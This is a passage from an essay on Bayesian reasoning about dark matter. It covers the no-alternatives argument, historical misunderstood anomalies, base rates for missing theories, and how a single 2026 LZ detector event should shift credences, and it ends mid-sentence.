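Two theories with identical predictions count as one, and so do theories that differ only in the value of a parameter. Without these rules, anyone could create endless alternatives by changing a number slightly.

Dawid and colleagues make five assumptions. First, given the number of alternatives, the failure to find one has no further bearing on whether the theory is adequate. Second, the difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives. Third, scientists are no more likely to miss every alternative when more exist, and no less likely when the problem is harder. Fourth, the theory is no more likely to be adequate when there are more alternatives. Fifth, there are at least two possible numbers of alternatives, both with nonzero probability, where the larger number makes scientists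 less likely to miss every alternative and the theory less likely to be adequate.

The proof is easiest to follow at a fixed level of difficulty. Let yₖ be the probability that there are exactly k alternatives. If there are k, let tₖ be the probability that the theory is adequate and fₖ the probability that scientists have found no alternative. Then

P(T) = Σ yₖtₖ

P(F) = Σ yₖfₖ

P(T and F) = Σ yₖtₖfₖ.

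The last line uses the assumption that T and F are unrelated once k is given. The failure supports the theory if P(T and F) is greater than P(T) × P(F). Subtracting one from the other and grouping the terms in pairs gives

P(T and F) − P(T)P(F) = Σ yᵢyₖ(tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢ − fₖ),

where the sum runs over all pairs with i smaller than k. Neither bracket can be negative, because adequacy and failure never become more probable as alternatives multiply. At least one pair makes both brackets positive, so the sum is positive and P(T | F) is greater than P(T). The full proof adds up these sums over all levels of difficulty. It also works if there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as that is not certain.

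For example, suppose a theory has either one alternative or nine, with equal probability. If scientists were equally likely to have found any of the possible theories, and exactly one of them is adequate, the theory they have is adequate with probability 0.5 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so its prior probability is 0.3. Suppose also that scientists would have missed the alternative with probability 0.8 if there were only one, and all of them with probability 0.2 if there were nine. Their failure to find any alternative then raises the credence in the theory to 0.42.

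### Hard problems and weak confirmation

Scientists may also fail to find an alternative because the problem is too hard for them. Dawid and colleagues point out that the failure can support this explanation more than it supports the theory. In the example, suppose there is a 0.5 chance that the problem is too hard, in which case scientists would have found no alternative whether or not one existed. Their failure then raises the credence in the theory only from 0.30 to 0.34, while the credence that the problem is too hard rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

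Lack of effort has a similar effect. If only a few people have looked, they might miss one alternative with probability 0.95 and all nine with probability 0.85. Their failure raises the credence in the theory from 0.30 to 0.31. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) concludes that scientists have more need to develop many rival theories when experimental tests are scarce. Following that advice would also make the no-alternatives argument more informative, because failing to find an alternative is stronger evidence after a serious search.

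Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the theorem guarantees only some confirmation, which may be negligible depending on the starting probabilities. If the chance that there is only one alternative is 0.01 instead of 0.5, and the problem is not too hard, failing to find an alternative raises the theory's probability only from 0.10 to 0.12. Menon thinks Dawid's larger programme, which defends confidence in theories that nobody can yet test, cannot rely on the argument in this form. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the starting probabilities the argument needs are plausible in a successful research field.

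That reply relies on a "meta-inductive" argument that Dawid and colleagues sketch but do not formalise. If similar theories in the same field have often made correct predictions, there were probably few alternatives to them, and the same may be true of the new theory. The Dawid–Wells model of supersymmetry also uses a field's record of success to guide the priors.

Other critics question the assumptions. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument* argues that the proof begs the question against an empiricist, since it cannot convince anyone who did not already accept non-empirical confirmation. The assumption that difficulty is independent of the number of alternatives is less of a problem, because *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* proves the theorem without it.

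The theorem is correct, but it gives only the direction of the change. The size of the change depends on judgements about how many alternatives there could be, how difficult the problem is, and how hard people have looked.

### Dark matter as the only theory left

Cosmologists reason this way about dark matter. It fits observations from galaxies to the early universe, and after more than forty years no rival fits all of them. The argument of Dawid and colleagues implies that the lack of such a rival should raise the credence that unseen matter is the right explanation.

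The increase should be moderate at most, because so few people have looked for a rival. Its size also depends on whether the theory of Skordis and Złośnik counts as a rival or as a kind of dark matter, since it includes a field that behaves like matter.

The argument is only as strong as the physical objections to MOND. In *Limiting Reduction and Modified Gravity*, Antoniou and Lorenzetti add one that does not depend on any particular observation. A new theory normally has to reproduce the old one where the old one works, and they argue that MOND does not reproduce Newtonian gravity in a fully non-arbitrary way. The formula that joins the two regimes is a choice, whereas general relativity yields Newton's law for weak gravity and low speeds without any such choice. This objection lowers MOND's prior, but it need not lower the credence in a deeper theory that would imply the formula.

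### MOND as the only theory left

MOND's supporters make the opposite argument, that MOND is the only theory left for explaining galaxies because dark matter is not a real competitor. One reason they give is that nobody could refute dark matter. McGaugh complained in 2015 that if physicists do not find WIMPs, they can turn to axions and then keep inventing other candidates indefinitely.

Ruling out dark matter because it is hard to refute would require some reason to expect the true theory to be easy to refute today. A theory that could accommodate any observation would be empty, but particular kinds of dark matter do make testable predictions. The general hypothesis is hard to test mainly because physicists do not know which kind to test, and their ignorance does not make unseen matter any less likely to exist.

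Another reason is that dark matter can reproduce the regularities of galaxies only through complicated simulations with adjustable settings, while MOND gives them directly. But the true explanation need not be direct, and exploding stars and flowing gas may really produce these regularities. The expectation that the LHC would find superpartners rested on a similar preference for natural explanations, and it failed.

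A third argument starts from MOND's successful predictions. Merritt (2021) writes in *MOND and Methodology* that of the two viable theories of cosmology, only MOND has repeatedly made correct novel predictions. This record could also bear on how many alternatives exist. If many theories could explain flat rotation curves, a theory built for that purpose would seldom get other facts right. MOND's success with faint, diffuse galaxies would then suggest that only a few theories are possible.

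But the number of theories that nobody has thought of is the same whether one starts from MOND or from dark matter. Evidence that this number is small lowers the credence in the catch-all and raises it in both dark matter and modified gravity. If it halved the odds of the catch-all in the first example, dark matter would rise from 0.80 to 0.84 and modified gravity from 0.10 to 0.11, and the odds between them would stay at 8 to 1. MOND's successes with galaxies already count in its favour through the Bayes factor, so a bonus for novelty would count them twice.

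### Unknown kinds of dark matter

Even a sound no-alternatives argument for dark matter would not support any specific particle. Dawid and colleagues describe a similar situation before the discovery of the Higgs boson. From the 1980s, physicists strongly believed in the general mechanism because they had found no alternative, but they did not particularly trust any specific version of it. Physicists have proposed many versions of dark matter, and nothing suggests that the list is complete.

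Failed searches for known candidates make it more probable that dark matter is something nobody has proposed. Suppose a physicist assigns 0.45 to WIMPs, 0.20 to axions, 0.25 to a kind of dark matter nobody has proposed, and 0.10 to everything else. If searches with a 0.8 chance of detecting WIMPs, should they be the dark matter, find nothing, the probability of the unproposed kind rises from 0.25 to about 0.39.

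| Hypothesis | Before | After, if the searches could not detect the unknown kind | After, if they had a 0.3 chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIMP | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Axion | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Unknown kind of dark matter | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Everything else | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The last column is there because a xenon detector can register particles that nobody predicted if they collide with xenon often enough. Either way, the physicist should be more than 80% confident that dark matter exists, but no more than 40% confident in any single candidate.

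## How often scientists have misunderstood an anomaly

The credence that the catch-all hypothesis deserves depends partly on how often scientists have misunderstood anomalies, which are observations that accepted theory does not explain. Scientists have sometimes been wrong about what kind of explanation was needed. In some well-known cases the cause was an unseen object, and in others it was a false law or an ordinary effect that people had underestimated.

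### What a total misunderstanding would be

If physicists expected WIMPs and found axions, their mistake would be limited, because unseen matter would still explain the missing mass. The misunderstanding would be total if none of the hypotheses under consideration involved even the right kind of cause, or if the problem itself were badly stated. This could happen in four ways.

The right theory may be missing from the list. It could, for example, be an unknown theory whose predictions resemble those of cold dark matter. The first sign would be an observation that is improbable under every listed theory. The case for a new theory would become strong only when somebody formulated it and it correctly predicted something other than that observation.

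An anomaly may have several causes when physicists are looking for one, as happened with the Coma cluster. Part of the mass that Zwicky missed in 1933 was hot gas, which his telescopes could not detect. He also used a distance scale that made the cluster seem about eight times closer than it is, which exaggerated its ratio of mass to light about eightfold. Most of the discrepancy remains, and it could also have more than one cause, such as one in galaxies and another in clusters. Evidence for this would be a detected particle too rare to supply all the missing mass, or a single-cause theory that needs different parameter values in different places, as MOND does in clusters.

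A shared assumption, such as standard gravity, may distort the data. Milgrom (2019), in *MOND vs. dark matter in light of historical parallels*, points out that if MOND is right, astronomers are mapping "phantom" matter that does not exist when they subtract the visible matter from the mass they infer with Newton's law. In some arrangements of galaxies the phantom density would be negative, and clearly measuring a negative density would expose the mistake. Smaller assumptions, such as circular orbits, could distort the results for particular galaxies but could not produce the whole mass discrepancy, because the evidence from lensing and the microwave background does not depend on them.

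The concepts used to describe an anomaly may also be wrong. Asking how much mass is missing assumes that the extra gravity comes from some amount of matter in some place. If the line between matter and gravity is as blurred as Martens and Lehmkuhl think, the choice between dark matter and modified gravity may have no correct answer. Showing this would take a successful theory that does without the distinction and predicts something its rivals do not, since no single measurement could show it.

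The concept of dark matter has changed before. For about a century, according to *The Dark Side of the Universe* (2021), the term meant ordinary matter too faint to see. Allzén found in 2024 that until at least the late 1950s astronomers used it both for mass they inferred from motions and for dust that blocks starlight. The Dutch astronomer Jan Oort used the motions of stars to estimate how much light dark matter would absorb, which made sense only if the same kind of matter both affected the stars' motions and blocked their light.

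### Uranus and Mercury

By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was not following the orbit that Newton's law predicted. Some, including the British Astronomer Royal George Airy, suspected that the law failed so far from the Sun, while others suspected an unseen planet. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently calculated where the planet would have to be, and in September 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune almost exactly where Le Verrier had predicted it would appear in the sky. But Le Verrier had overestimated its distance from the Sun by about a fifth and its mass by about a factor of two.

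In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. Its elliptical orbit slowly turns, and even after accounting for the pull of the other planets, he found that it turned 38 arcseconds a century too far, about a hundredth of a degree. Simon Newcomb later corrected the figure to 43. Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit. As *Theoretical terms of contemporary cosmology as intellectual artifacts* (2017) recounts, an observer reported seeing it. Le Verrier admitted that the object was not massive enough to explain the effect, but he kept believing in Vulcan even after later predictions of its appearance failed.

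Others tried to change the law of gravity, including Asaph Hall in 1894 and Newcomb in 1895 (*Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence*, 2014). If gravity weakens as 1/r²⁺ᵟ instead of 1/r², a nearly circular orbit turns by an extra δ/2 of a full circle each revolution. Mercury sweeps out about 540 million arcseconds in a century, so explaining its extra 43 arcseconds requires δ to be about 0.00000016. The same law would turn the Moon's orbit by about 140 extra arcseconds a century, and by 1903 precise calculations of the Moon's motion had ruled that out.

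In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity gives the right figure without adjustment. It predicts that Mercury's perihelion advances each orbit by an extra fraction of a turn of about 3GM/(dc²), where M is the Sun's mass, d is Mercury's distance from it and c is the speed of light. This comes to 8 × 10⁻⁸, or 43 arcseconds a century. People who had doubted Newton's law were therefore right, but their proposed replacements were wrong. Similarly, our theory of gravity could need changing even if MOND is false.

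Cirelli and colleagues ask whether dark matter will turn out like Neptune or like Vulcan. One important difference is that astronomers inferred Vulcan from a single number, which a planet, a ring of dust or a new force law could each be adjusted to match. They inferred Neptune from decades of changing deviations, which fixed its position in the sky. The evidence for dark matter is more like the evidence for Neptune, since it comes from several kinds of observation, but searches guided by the theory have not found dark matter.

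### Missing energy in beta decay

In beta decay, an atomic nucleus emits an electron. Physicists expected every electron from the same kind of nucleus to carry the same energy, because the nucleus loses a fixed amount, but the energies varied. For bismuth-210, *NEUTRINOS* (2016) gives a maximum of 1,050 keV and a mean of 390 keV. In 1927 Charles Ellis and William Wooster measured the heat released by a sample and found that it matched the mean, so energy loss inside the sample could not explain the variation.

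Niels Bohr argued in 1929 that physicists should give up the conservation of energy. *Construction and Analysis of a Many-Body Neutrino model* (2009) notes that this was less shocking then than it sounds now, because Einstein had briefly proposed something similar in 1910 and Walther Nernst had suggested in 1916 that energy might be conserved only statistically. Wolfgang Pauli disagreed, and in a letter of 4 December 1930 he proposed, as a "desperate remedy", that a light, electrically neutral particle carries off the missing energy.

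The evidence favoured Pauli long before anyone detected his particle, now called the neutrino. If energy were conserved only on average, some electrons could carry more energy than the nucleus lost, but the measured electron energies stopped sharply at that limit. Bohr accepted Pauli's view by 1936, and Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected neutrinos in 1956.

Pauli also hoped that his particle would solve a second problem. Physicists thought that a nitrogen nucleus contained 14 protons and 7 electrons. Each of these has a spin of one half, and an odd number of such particles cannot have the whole-number spin that nitrogen has. Pauli proposed that the nucleus also contained his particle, which would make the number even. But the two problems had different causes. James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, and the nitrogen nucleus turned out to contain 7 protons and 7 neutrons. In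 Enrico Fermi's 1934 theory, Pauli's particle, the neutrino, comes into existence only when a nucleus decays.

### The solar neutrino deficit

Nuclear fusion in the Sun should produce neutrinos, and in 1964 Raymond Davis and John Bahcall proposed to count some of them. Davis put a large tank of cleaning fluid in a South Dakota gold mine. Solar neutrinos would turn a few of the fluid's chlorine atoms into argon each month. In 1968 he reported a rate below 3 solar neutrino units. One unit is one captured neutrino per second for every 10³⁶ target atoms. According to *Solar neutrinos* (2025), Bahcall's predictions from five models of the Sun were 21, 11, 7.7, 4.4 and 11 units.

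For a decade or more, physicists usually blamed the solar model for the missing neutrinos. This was reasonable, because a 1% error in the temperature at the Sun's centre would change the predicted number of high-energy neutrinos by about 30%, whereas the standard model of particle physics had passed thousands of laboratory tests (Bahcall 2004, *Solving the Mystery of the Missing Neutrinos*). Bruno Pontecorvo and Vladimir Gribov had suggested the right answer in 1969, that electron neutrinos turn into other types on their way to Earth, but very few physicists took it seriously. As late as 1990, Howard Georgi and Michael Luke wrote that the problem probably had nothing to do with particle physics.

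In 1997, measurements of the speed of sound inside the Sun agreed with the solar model to within 0.1%, which made an error in the model much less likely. In 2001, the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada combined its count of electron neutrinos with data from a Japanese detector that also had some sensitivity to the other types. The total matched Bahcall's prediction, and only about a third of the neutrinos were still electron neutrinos.

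Davis had counted correctly, but physicists had wrongly assumed that solar neutrinos would arrive as the only type his tank could detect. In the 1990s two experiments that used gallium instead of chlorine also found a deficit, but they relied on the same assumption.

### The luminiferous aether

Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light waves needed a medium, as sound needs air, and called it the luminiferous aether. Augustin Fresnel's wave theory, which assumed this medium, explained reflection, refraction and polarization. It also implied that the shadow of a round disc should have a bright spot at its centre, which experiments confirmed. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, recalls James Clerk Maxwell's remark that no other theoretical entity in natural philosophy was better confirmed.

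If the Earth moves through the aether at speed v, light should take slightly longer to go out and back along the direction of motion than across it. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared the two travel times in an apparatus with perpendicular light paths of length L, about 11 metres. Turning the apparatus should have shifted the interference pattern by 2Lv²/(λc²) fringes, where λ is the wavelength of the light and c is its speed. At the Earth's orbital speed of 30 kilometres per second, that is about 0.4 fringes. Any real shift was less than a twentieth of this.

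In 1887 Michelson and Morley tried to measure the Earth's speed through the aether. Their experiment had a high chance of detecting the motion if the theory was right, but it found none. Physicists kept the aether, and George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through it shrink by just enough to hide the effect. In 1905 Einstein derived Lorentz's equations without any aether, by assuming that the laws of physics and the speed of light are the same for all observers in steady motion. The speed that Michelson and Morley had tried to measure did not exist. For eighteen years, physicists had shifted credence from the original aether theory to modified versions of it, because no one had yet proposed the right theory.

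### The Pioneer anomaly

In 1998 a team reported that two spacecraft leaving the solar system, Pioneer 10 and 11, had an unexplained acceleration towards the Sun of about 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared, roughly seven times MOND's a₀. Many people saw this as a failure of the inverse-square law. Others suggested that the spacecraft were radiating more heat away from the Sun than towards it, which would push them sunward because radiation carries momentum. For a craft of about 240 kilograms, an imbalance of only 63 watts would produce the reported acceleration, and each craft's plutonium generators produced over 2,000 watts of heat.

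In 2001 Anderson, Lau and colleagues concluded in *Search for a Standard Explanation of the Pioneer Anomaly* that the data did not support the heat models proposed by then. *A Route to Understanding of the Pioneer Anomaly* suggested a better test. Plutonium-238 has a half-life of 87.74 years, so if heat was the cause, the acceleration should fall by about a fifth over 30 years. The 11.5 years of data analysed until then had shown no such decline.

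Turyshev, Toth and colleagues (2012), in *Support for the thermal origin of the Pioneer anomaly*, recovered the old records and built a detailed thermal model of Pioneer 10. Heat accounted for about 80% of the anomalous acceleration, and the uncertainty was large enough to cover the rest. The longer dataset also fitted an acceleration that declined over time. *On the possible onset of the Pioneer anomaly* (2015) puts the contribution of heat at only about 12% and still calls the anomaly a mystery. The 2012 result is more convincing because a separate analysis of the tracking data gave estimates of the heat contribution consistent with the thermal model.

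The right cause had been among the candidates from the start, but the anomaly's discoverers had underestimated it. A small neglected effect seems unlikely to explain the missing mass, a discrepancy of a factor of five or more in many different systems. It could more easily explain a subtle anomaly, such as the one some astronomers report in wide binary stars.

### The Higgs boson and gravitational waves

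Some long searches succeeded. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and found it in 2012. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and the LIGO detectors recorded one in 2015.

In both cases theory predicted how strong the signal should be. The standard model left the Higgs boson's mass open, but for each possible mass it specified how often the LHC would produce the particle and how it would decay, so the LHC was bound to find it or rule out the standard version. For gravitational waves, general relativity gives the strength of the signal from two merging stars of known mass and distance. In 2010 the LIGO team and its European partner Virgo estimated that their first detectors would probably register a merger of neutron stars only about once in fifty years. Two years of searching therefore had about a 0.04 chance of detecting one, and finding none would lower a credence of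 0.95 only to 0.948.

In 1934 Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls used the known lifetimes of beta decays to show that the neutrino's cross-section must be below 10⁻⁴⁴ cm² at an energy of 2.3 MeV, as *Supernova Model Discrimination with Hyper-Kamiokande* (2020) reports. Such a particle would typically pass through a thousand light-years of solid matter, so the failure to detect it over the next two decades was almost no evidence against its existence.

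Theorists could lower the signal they expected from WIMPs, as they did for superpartners and proton decay. Physicists therefore cannot explain the null results by saying that theory made a fixed prediction below the detectors' reach, and they cannot treat the searches as a decisive test like the LHC's search for the Higgs boson.

### What base rate the cases support

If we count an anomaly as totally misunderstood when nobody formulated the right explanation within ten years of it becoming clear, then Mercury and the aether qualify, out of the six anomalies. For Uranus, beta decay, solar neutrinos and the Pioneer spacecraft, somebody had suggested the right explanation within ten years, even if few people believed it.

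With so few cases, the raw fraction is a poor estimate. Laplace's rule of succession treats every possible rate as equally probable beforehand and gives (m + 1)/(n + 2) when m of n cases qualify. The table applies the rule to several reference classes, or sets of cases treated as comparable.

| Cases counted | Right explanation missing | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| All six anomalies | 2 of 6 | 0.38 |
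| Unexplained motions under gravity: Uranus, Mercury, Pioneer | 1 of 3 | 0.40 |
| The same, plus two less famous cases | 1 of 5 | 0.29 |
| Anomalies since 1900: beta decay, solar neutrinos, Pioneer | 0 of 3 | 0.20 |
| The same, plus the Higgs boson and gravitational waves | 0 of 5 | 0.14 |
| Those of the six that stayed open for over 50 years: Mercury | 1 of 1 | 0.67 |

Two less famous cases also involve planetary orbits. Jupiter and Saturn moved irregularly, which Laplace explained in 1785 by their ordinary gravitational pull on each other. *General relativity and cosmology* (2015) notes that a further discrepancy in the orbit of Uranus made astronomers suspect another planet beyond Neptune. The discrepancy disappeared in 1993, when Myles Standish used a better value for Neptune's mass.

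The missing mass is an unexplained motion under gravity, became known after 1900, and has been open for over 50 years. It therefore belongs to three classes, with estimates from 0.20 to 0.67, and there is no rule for choosing among them. This is the reference class problem. A narrower class resembles the missing mass more closely but contains fewer cases, and even the estimate from all six cases has a 90% range of about 0.13 to 0.66. The estimate also depends on when an anomaly is taken to begin. If the anomaly in beta decay began in 1914, when Chadwick first showed that the energies vary, Pauli's answer took 16 years, so the count becomes three of six and the estimate 0.50.

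People also remember cases selectively. Allzén asks why physicists count Neptune as part of dark matter's history but leave out the failure to find Vulcan. Milgrom, who says he writes as an advocate, compares MOND with the Copernican system, quantum physics and relativity, all of which succeeded. A fair sample would also include new laws that failed, such as Hall's law of gravity and Bohr's proposal that energy is not always conserved.

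Dramatic cases are easier to remember than dull ones. If historians remember every case in which the right theory was missing but only a fifth of the others, the four remembered successes represent twenty, and the right theory was missing in 2 of 22 cases, a rate of 0.09. Counting only solved anomalies creates the opposite bias. Anomalies that need an unknown theory probably take longer to solve, so a larger share of them is still open.

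The cases make it hard to defend a starting credence in a missing theory far below 0.1, and one several times higher is also defensible. This starting credence must then be updated on the evidence about the particular anomaly. Suppose the agreement between clusters, lensing and the microwave background is ten times as probable under the listed theories as under a missing one. A starting credence of 0.14 then falls to 0.02, and one of 0.67 falls to 0.17. The hypothesis of Vulcan never had support of this kind. The factor of ten would not apply to unknown theories that imitate cold dark matter.

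### The pessimistic induction

Laudan made a much broader count of this kind. He listed a dozen once-successful theories whose central entities do not exist according to current science, including the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, phlogiston (a substance that burning was supposed to release), caloric (a fluid of heat) and the aether. He guessed that there are about six such theories for every successful past theory whose entities do exist. The pessimistic induction concludes that today's successful theories will probably fail too. Applying Laudan's ratio directly to dark matter would give it a credence of about 1/7.

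Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, argues that even if most successful past theories were false, it does not follow that most successful current ones are. Suppose that true theories always succeed and false ones succeed 5% of the time. If 8 of 1,000 past theories were true, then 8 true theories and about 50 false ones succeeded, which is close to Laudan's ratio of six false to one true. If 500 of 1,000 current theories are true, then 500 true theories and 25 false ones succeed, so a successful theory has a 95% chance of being true. Success is equally good evidence in both periods, but the share of true theories among the candidates differs. Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, replies that the best-known form of the induction is not a fallacy and that its opponents should attack its premises.

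Lewis's point gives a reason to doubt the figure of 1/7 but does not supply a better one, since nobody knows what share of today's candidates are true. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, doubt that past theories can be counted in a neutral way, and ask how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there were. They recommend arguing about particular entities, such as atoms or neutrinos, from the evidence for each. For the missing mass, this means giving the historical rate much less weight than the lensing maps and the microwave background.

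Some of Laudan's examples show that a correct theory can also go a long time without success. Chemists largely abandoned atoms in the eighteenth century because atomic theory explained so little, and Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents had little success for about thirty years. A poor record therefore does not rule out either WIMPs or modified gravity.

Another reply is that parts of a failed theory often survive. In *How to Remain (Reasonably) Optimistic*, Worrall answers Laudan by pointing out that Fresnel's equations for light carried over into Maxwell's theory and outlasted the aether they were meant to describe. *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction* (2025) argues that what theories imply about observations tends to survive even when their entities do not, so an optimistic induction about observational implications is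 compatible with a pessimistic one about entities. On this view, physicists can be more confident about how the missing mass behaves than about what it is.

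## What one unexplained event should do to the credences

The newest anomaly in dark matter research is a single event, which LZ's xenon detector recorded on 16 June 2023 and LZ announced on 1 September 2026. It looked like a nucleus recoiling with 248 keV of energy, with statistical and systematic uncertainties of 23 keV each. LZ found it in 2.84 tonne-years of data, which Brookhaven Lab's *LZ Sees Surprising Result in Search for Dark Matter* gives as 220 live days. "We are not claiming to have seen dark matter," LZ's spokesperson Rick Gaitskell says in SLAC's *LZ sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026).

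The simplest WIMPs would cause many recoils of a few keV for every one near 248 keV, so the standard searches stop at much lower energies. LZ extended its energy window to about 270 keV to look for particles that interact in less simple ways. *First constraints on WIMP-nucleon effective field theory couplings* reports no significant excess in LZ's one earlier search of this kind, which used 60 live days of data.

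### Why known backgrounds struggle to explain it

Most background events in liquid xenon are electron recoils, which leave more free electrons than nuclear recoils and so produce a larger second flash. Bandyopadhyay, Ramasamy and TP (2026), in *The Electron-Recoil Response Tail and the LZ High-Energy Event Background*, reconstructed the event as an electron recoil and got an energy of about 70 keV. A typical electron recoil of that energy leaves about 1,240 free electrons. This event left 269, 4.7 standard deviations below the average.

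LZ expected 0.0106 ± 0.0008 background events in the range of first-flash sizes that contains the event. The case for something unusual depends almost entirely on that number. The supplement to LZ's paper, which Bandyopadhyay and colleagues quote, describes the timing of the first flash as compatible with either kind of recoil.

### Local and global significance

LZ compared the data with many models of dark matter, which differ in the particle's mass and in how it interacts. For each model, it calculated how often background alone would favour that model at least as strongly as the real data do. The best-fitting model gives the local significance of 3.4 standard deviations (3.4 sigma), or a probability of about 1 in 3,000. But testing many models makes it more likely that one will fit a fluctuation. The global significance allows for this by including how often background alone would produce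 an equally good fit to any of the models. LZ puts it at 2.6 sigma, or about 1 in 215. The correction is about as large as it would be for 14 independent tests.

The global figure covers only the models in this one analysis. If physicists run 20 independent searches with no signal to find, there is a 9% chance that at least one reaches 2.6 sigma.

Both figures are probabilities of data like these if there is only background. They are not the probability that the event was background, so subtracting either from 1 does not give the probability that it was dark matter. The same distinction applied to Joe's drug test, where he was still probably a non-user after testing positive. *Has LZ seen a WIMP?* (telescoper, 2026) compares the implied odds to the chance that a reader was born on 16 June, which is 1 in 365 and lies between the local and global figures. The post adds that the event can be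 an unlikely product of known backgrounds without being likely to be a WIMP.

### A Bayes factor for one event

A rough Bayes factor needs only two numbers, the expected background b and the number of events s that a dark matter model predicts in the same region. If the average number of events is m, the probability of seeing exactly one is m × e⁻ᵐ. The Bayes factor for dark matter plus background against background alone is therefore

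(s + b)e⁻⁽ˢ⁺ᵇ⁾ / (b e⁻ᵇ) = (1 + s/b)e⁻ˢ.

With b = 0.0106, a model that predicts one event gets a factor of about 35, and no other prediction gives a noticeably larger factor. A model that predicts five events gets only 3.2, because just one event would then be unlikely.

Hardly any model predicted exactly one event. If a theory leaves the expected number of events open, its Bayes factor is an average over the possible values. Suppose each factor-of-ten interval from 0.0001 to 10 expected events is equally probable. The average is then about 9, because most of that range is far below one event, where the observation adds almost no support for the theory.

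The formula doesn't account for where in the region the event fell. Electron recoils that leak into the region should mostly lie near its upper edge, and this event lies well below that edge, so a full calculation with LZ's background model would give a larger factor. Under a common rule for large samples, 3.4 sigma corresponds to a likelihood ratio of at most about 320, but the rule is unreliable for one event. The increase in the factor would also depend on the part of the background model that is hardest to check.

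The prior should be the credence in dark matter that produces mostly high-energy recoils, since LZ did not see the low-energy recoils that simple WIMPs would cause. This prior is much smaller than the credence in WIMPs as a whole. Someone who has a credence of 0.17 in WIMPs after the failed searches, and assigns about 6% of that to WIMPs of this sort, has a prior of about 0.01. The table also shows a sceptic who starts at 0.001 and an optimist who starts at 0.1.

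| Prior | Posterior, factor of 35 | Posterior, factor of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

After the same result, the sceptic is almost sure that the event was not dark matter, while the optimist is undecided or fairly confident that it was. Most of their disagreement comes from their priors, as is usual when a Bayes factor is this small.

The credence in dark matter as a whole changes much less. Suppose it stands at 0.67, including the 0.01 for this kind of particle. A factor of 9 raises the 0.01 to 0.09, and after rescaling, the total for dark matter is 0.69 and modified gravity falls from 0.17 to 0.16. Even a factor of 35 would raise dark matter only to 0.75.

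### Backgrounds that the estimate may have missed

The factor of 35 assumes that the background is 0.0106 events. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues question whether the published information can establish that. In the simulation settings that LZ released, an electron recoil of about 70 keV has roughly a 1 in 8 million chance of landing in the event's region. Calibration data describe typical electron recoils well, but the estimate depends on the extreme tail of the distribution.

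The ordinary behaviour does little to fix the tail. Alternative distributions with exactly the same mean, variance and skewness as the released model, and with 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles that agree to about 1%, give tail probabilities that differ by a factor of more than 100,000. Even a distribution that agrees to 0.47% would make the electron recoils' contribution about as large as the whole background that LZ quotes, which would cut the factor of 35 to about 18. If the tail contributed 0.1 events, the factor would be 3.7.

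LZ points out that no events lie between this one and the main band of electron recoils, where a heavier tail should have put some. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues calculate that the gap is too narrow for its emptiness to be useful evidence, since all their distributions predict well under one event there. LZ also acknowledges a related uncertainty for two rare decays, of xenon-124 and iodine-125, that release 64 and 67 keV, but left it out of its statistical test.

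This criticism makes it hard to be certain of a number as small as 0.0106, but it does not show that the background is larger than LZ says. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues describe their distributions as counterexamples rather than physical models, and LZ has calibration data that outsiders have not seen.

A physicist can include that doubt in the calculation. Let c be the probability that the background model omits a source that would produce one such event on average. Even a small c matters, because such a source would have had a 0.37 chance of producing exactly one event, compared with 0.01 for the known background.

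| Probability c of a missing source | Bayes factor, exactly one event predicted | Bayes factor, spread-out prediction | Optimist's posterior, spread-out prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 9 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 26 | 7 | 0.43 |
| 0.05 | 13 | 3.7 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0.14 |

With c at 0.1, the sceptic's posterior stays below 0.01 for either prediction. The table somewhat understates the case for dark matter, because it assumes that the missing source would produce the right number of events. A source that could equally well have produced far more or far fewer would count for about a quarter as much. Still, with c at 0.05 or more, improving LZ's estimate of the known background would hardly change the result. Testing the ways the detector could misclassify events would be more useful, because it could reduce c.

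### Models written after the event

By 21 October, fifty days after the announcement, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues could cite 109 other papers on possible sources of the event. Most of the proposals have to explain a recoil near 248 keV without predicting many more at low energy.

The most popular solution is inelastic dark matter, in which a particle can bounce off a nucleus only by jumping to a slightly heavier state. The jump costs energy, so slow particles cannot scatter at all. If the two states differ by an energy δ, the slowest particle that can cause a recoil of energy E has speed

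v = (δ + E × M/μ) / √(2ME),

where M is the mass of the nucleus and μ is the reduced mass of the nucleus and the particle, here about nine-tenths of M. Masses are in energy units, and v is a fraction of the speed of light.

Di Mauro (2026), in *Dark Matter at the Kinematic Edge*, finds that a 1,000 GeV particle with δ of about 297 keV would fit. The formula gives it a minimum speed of about 700 kilometres per second. Di Mauro also considers the Higgsino, a supersymmetric partner of the Higgs boson, whose mass must be near 1,100 GeV to supply the right amount of dark matter. It needs δ of about 377 keV, which requires a speed of nearly 800 kilometres per second. Dark matter bound to our galaxy can reach the Earth at about that speed at most, so the Higgsino explanation depends on the fastest dark matter particles, which are also the rarest.

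Other models start from different physics:

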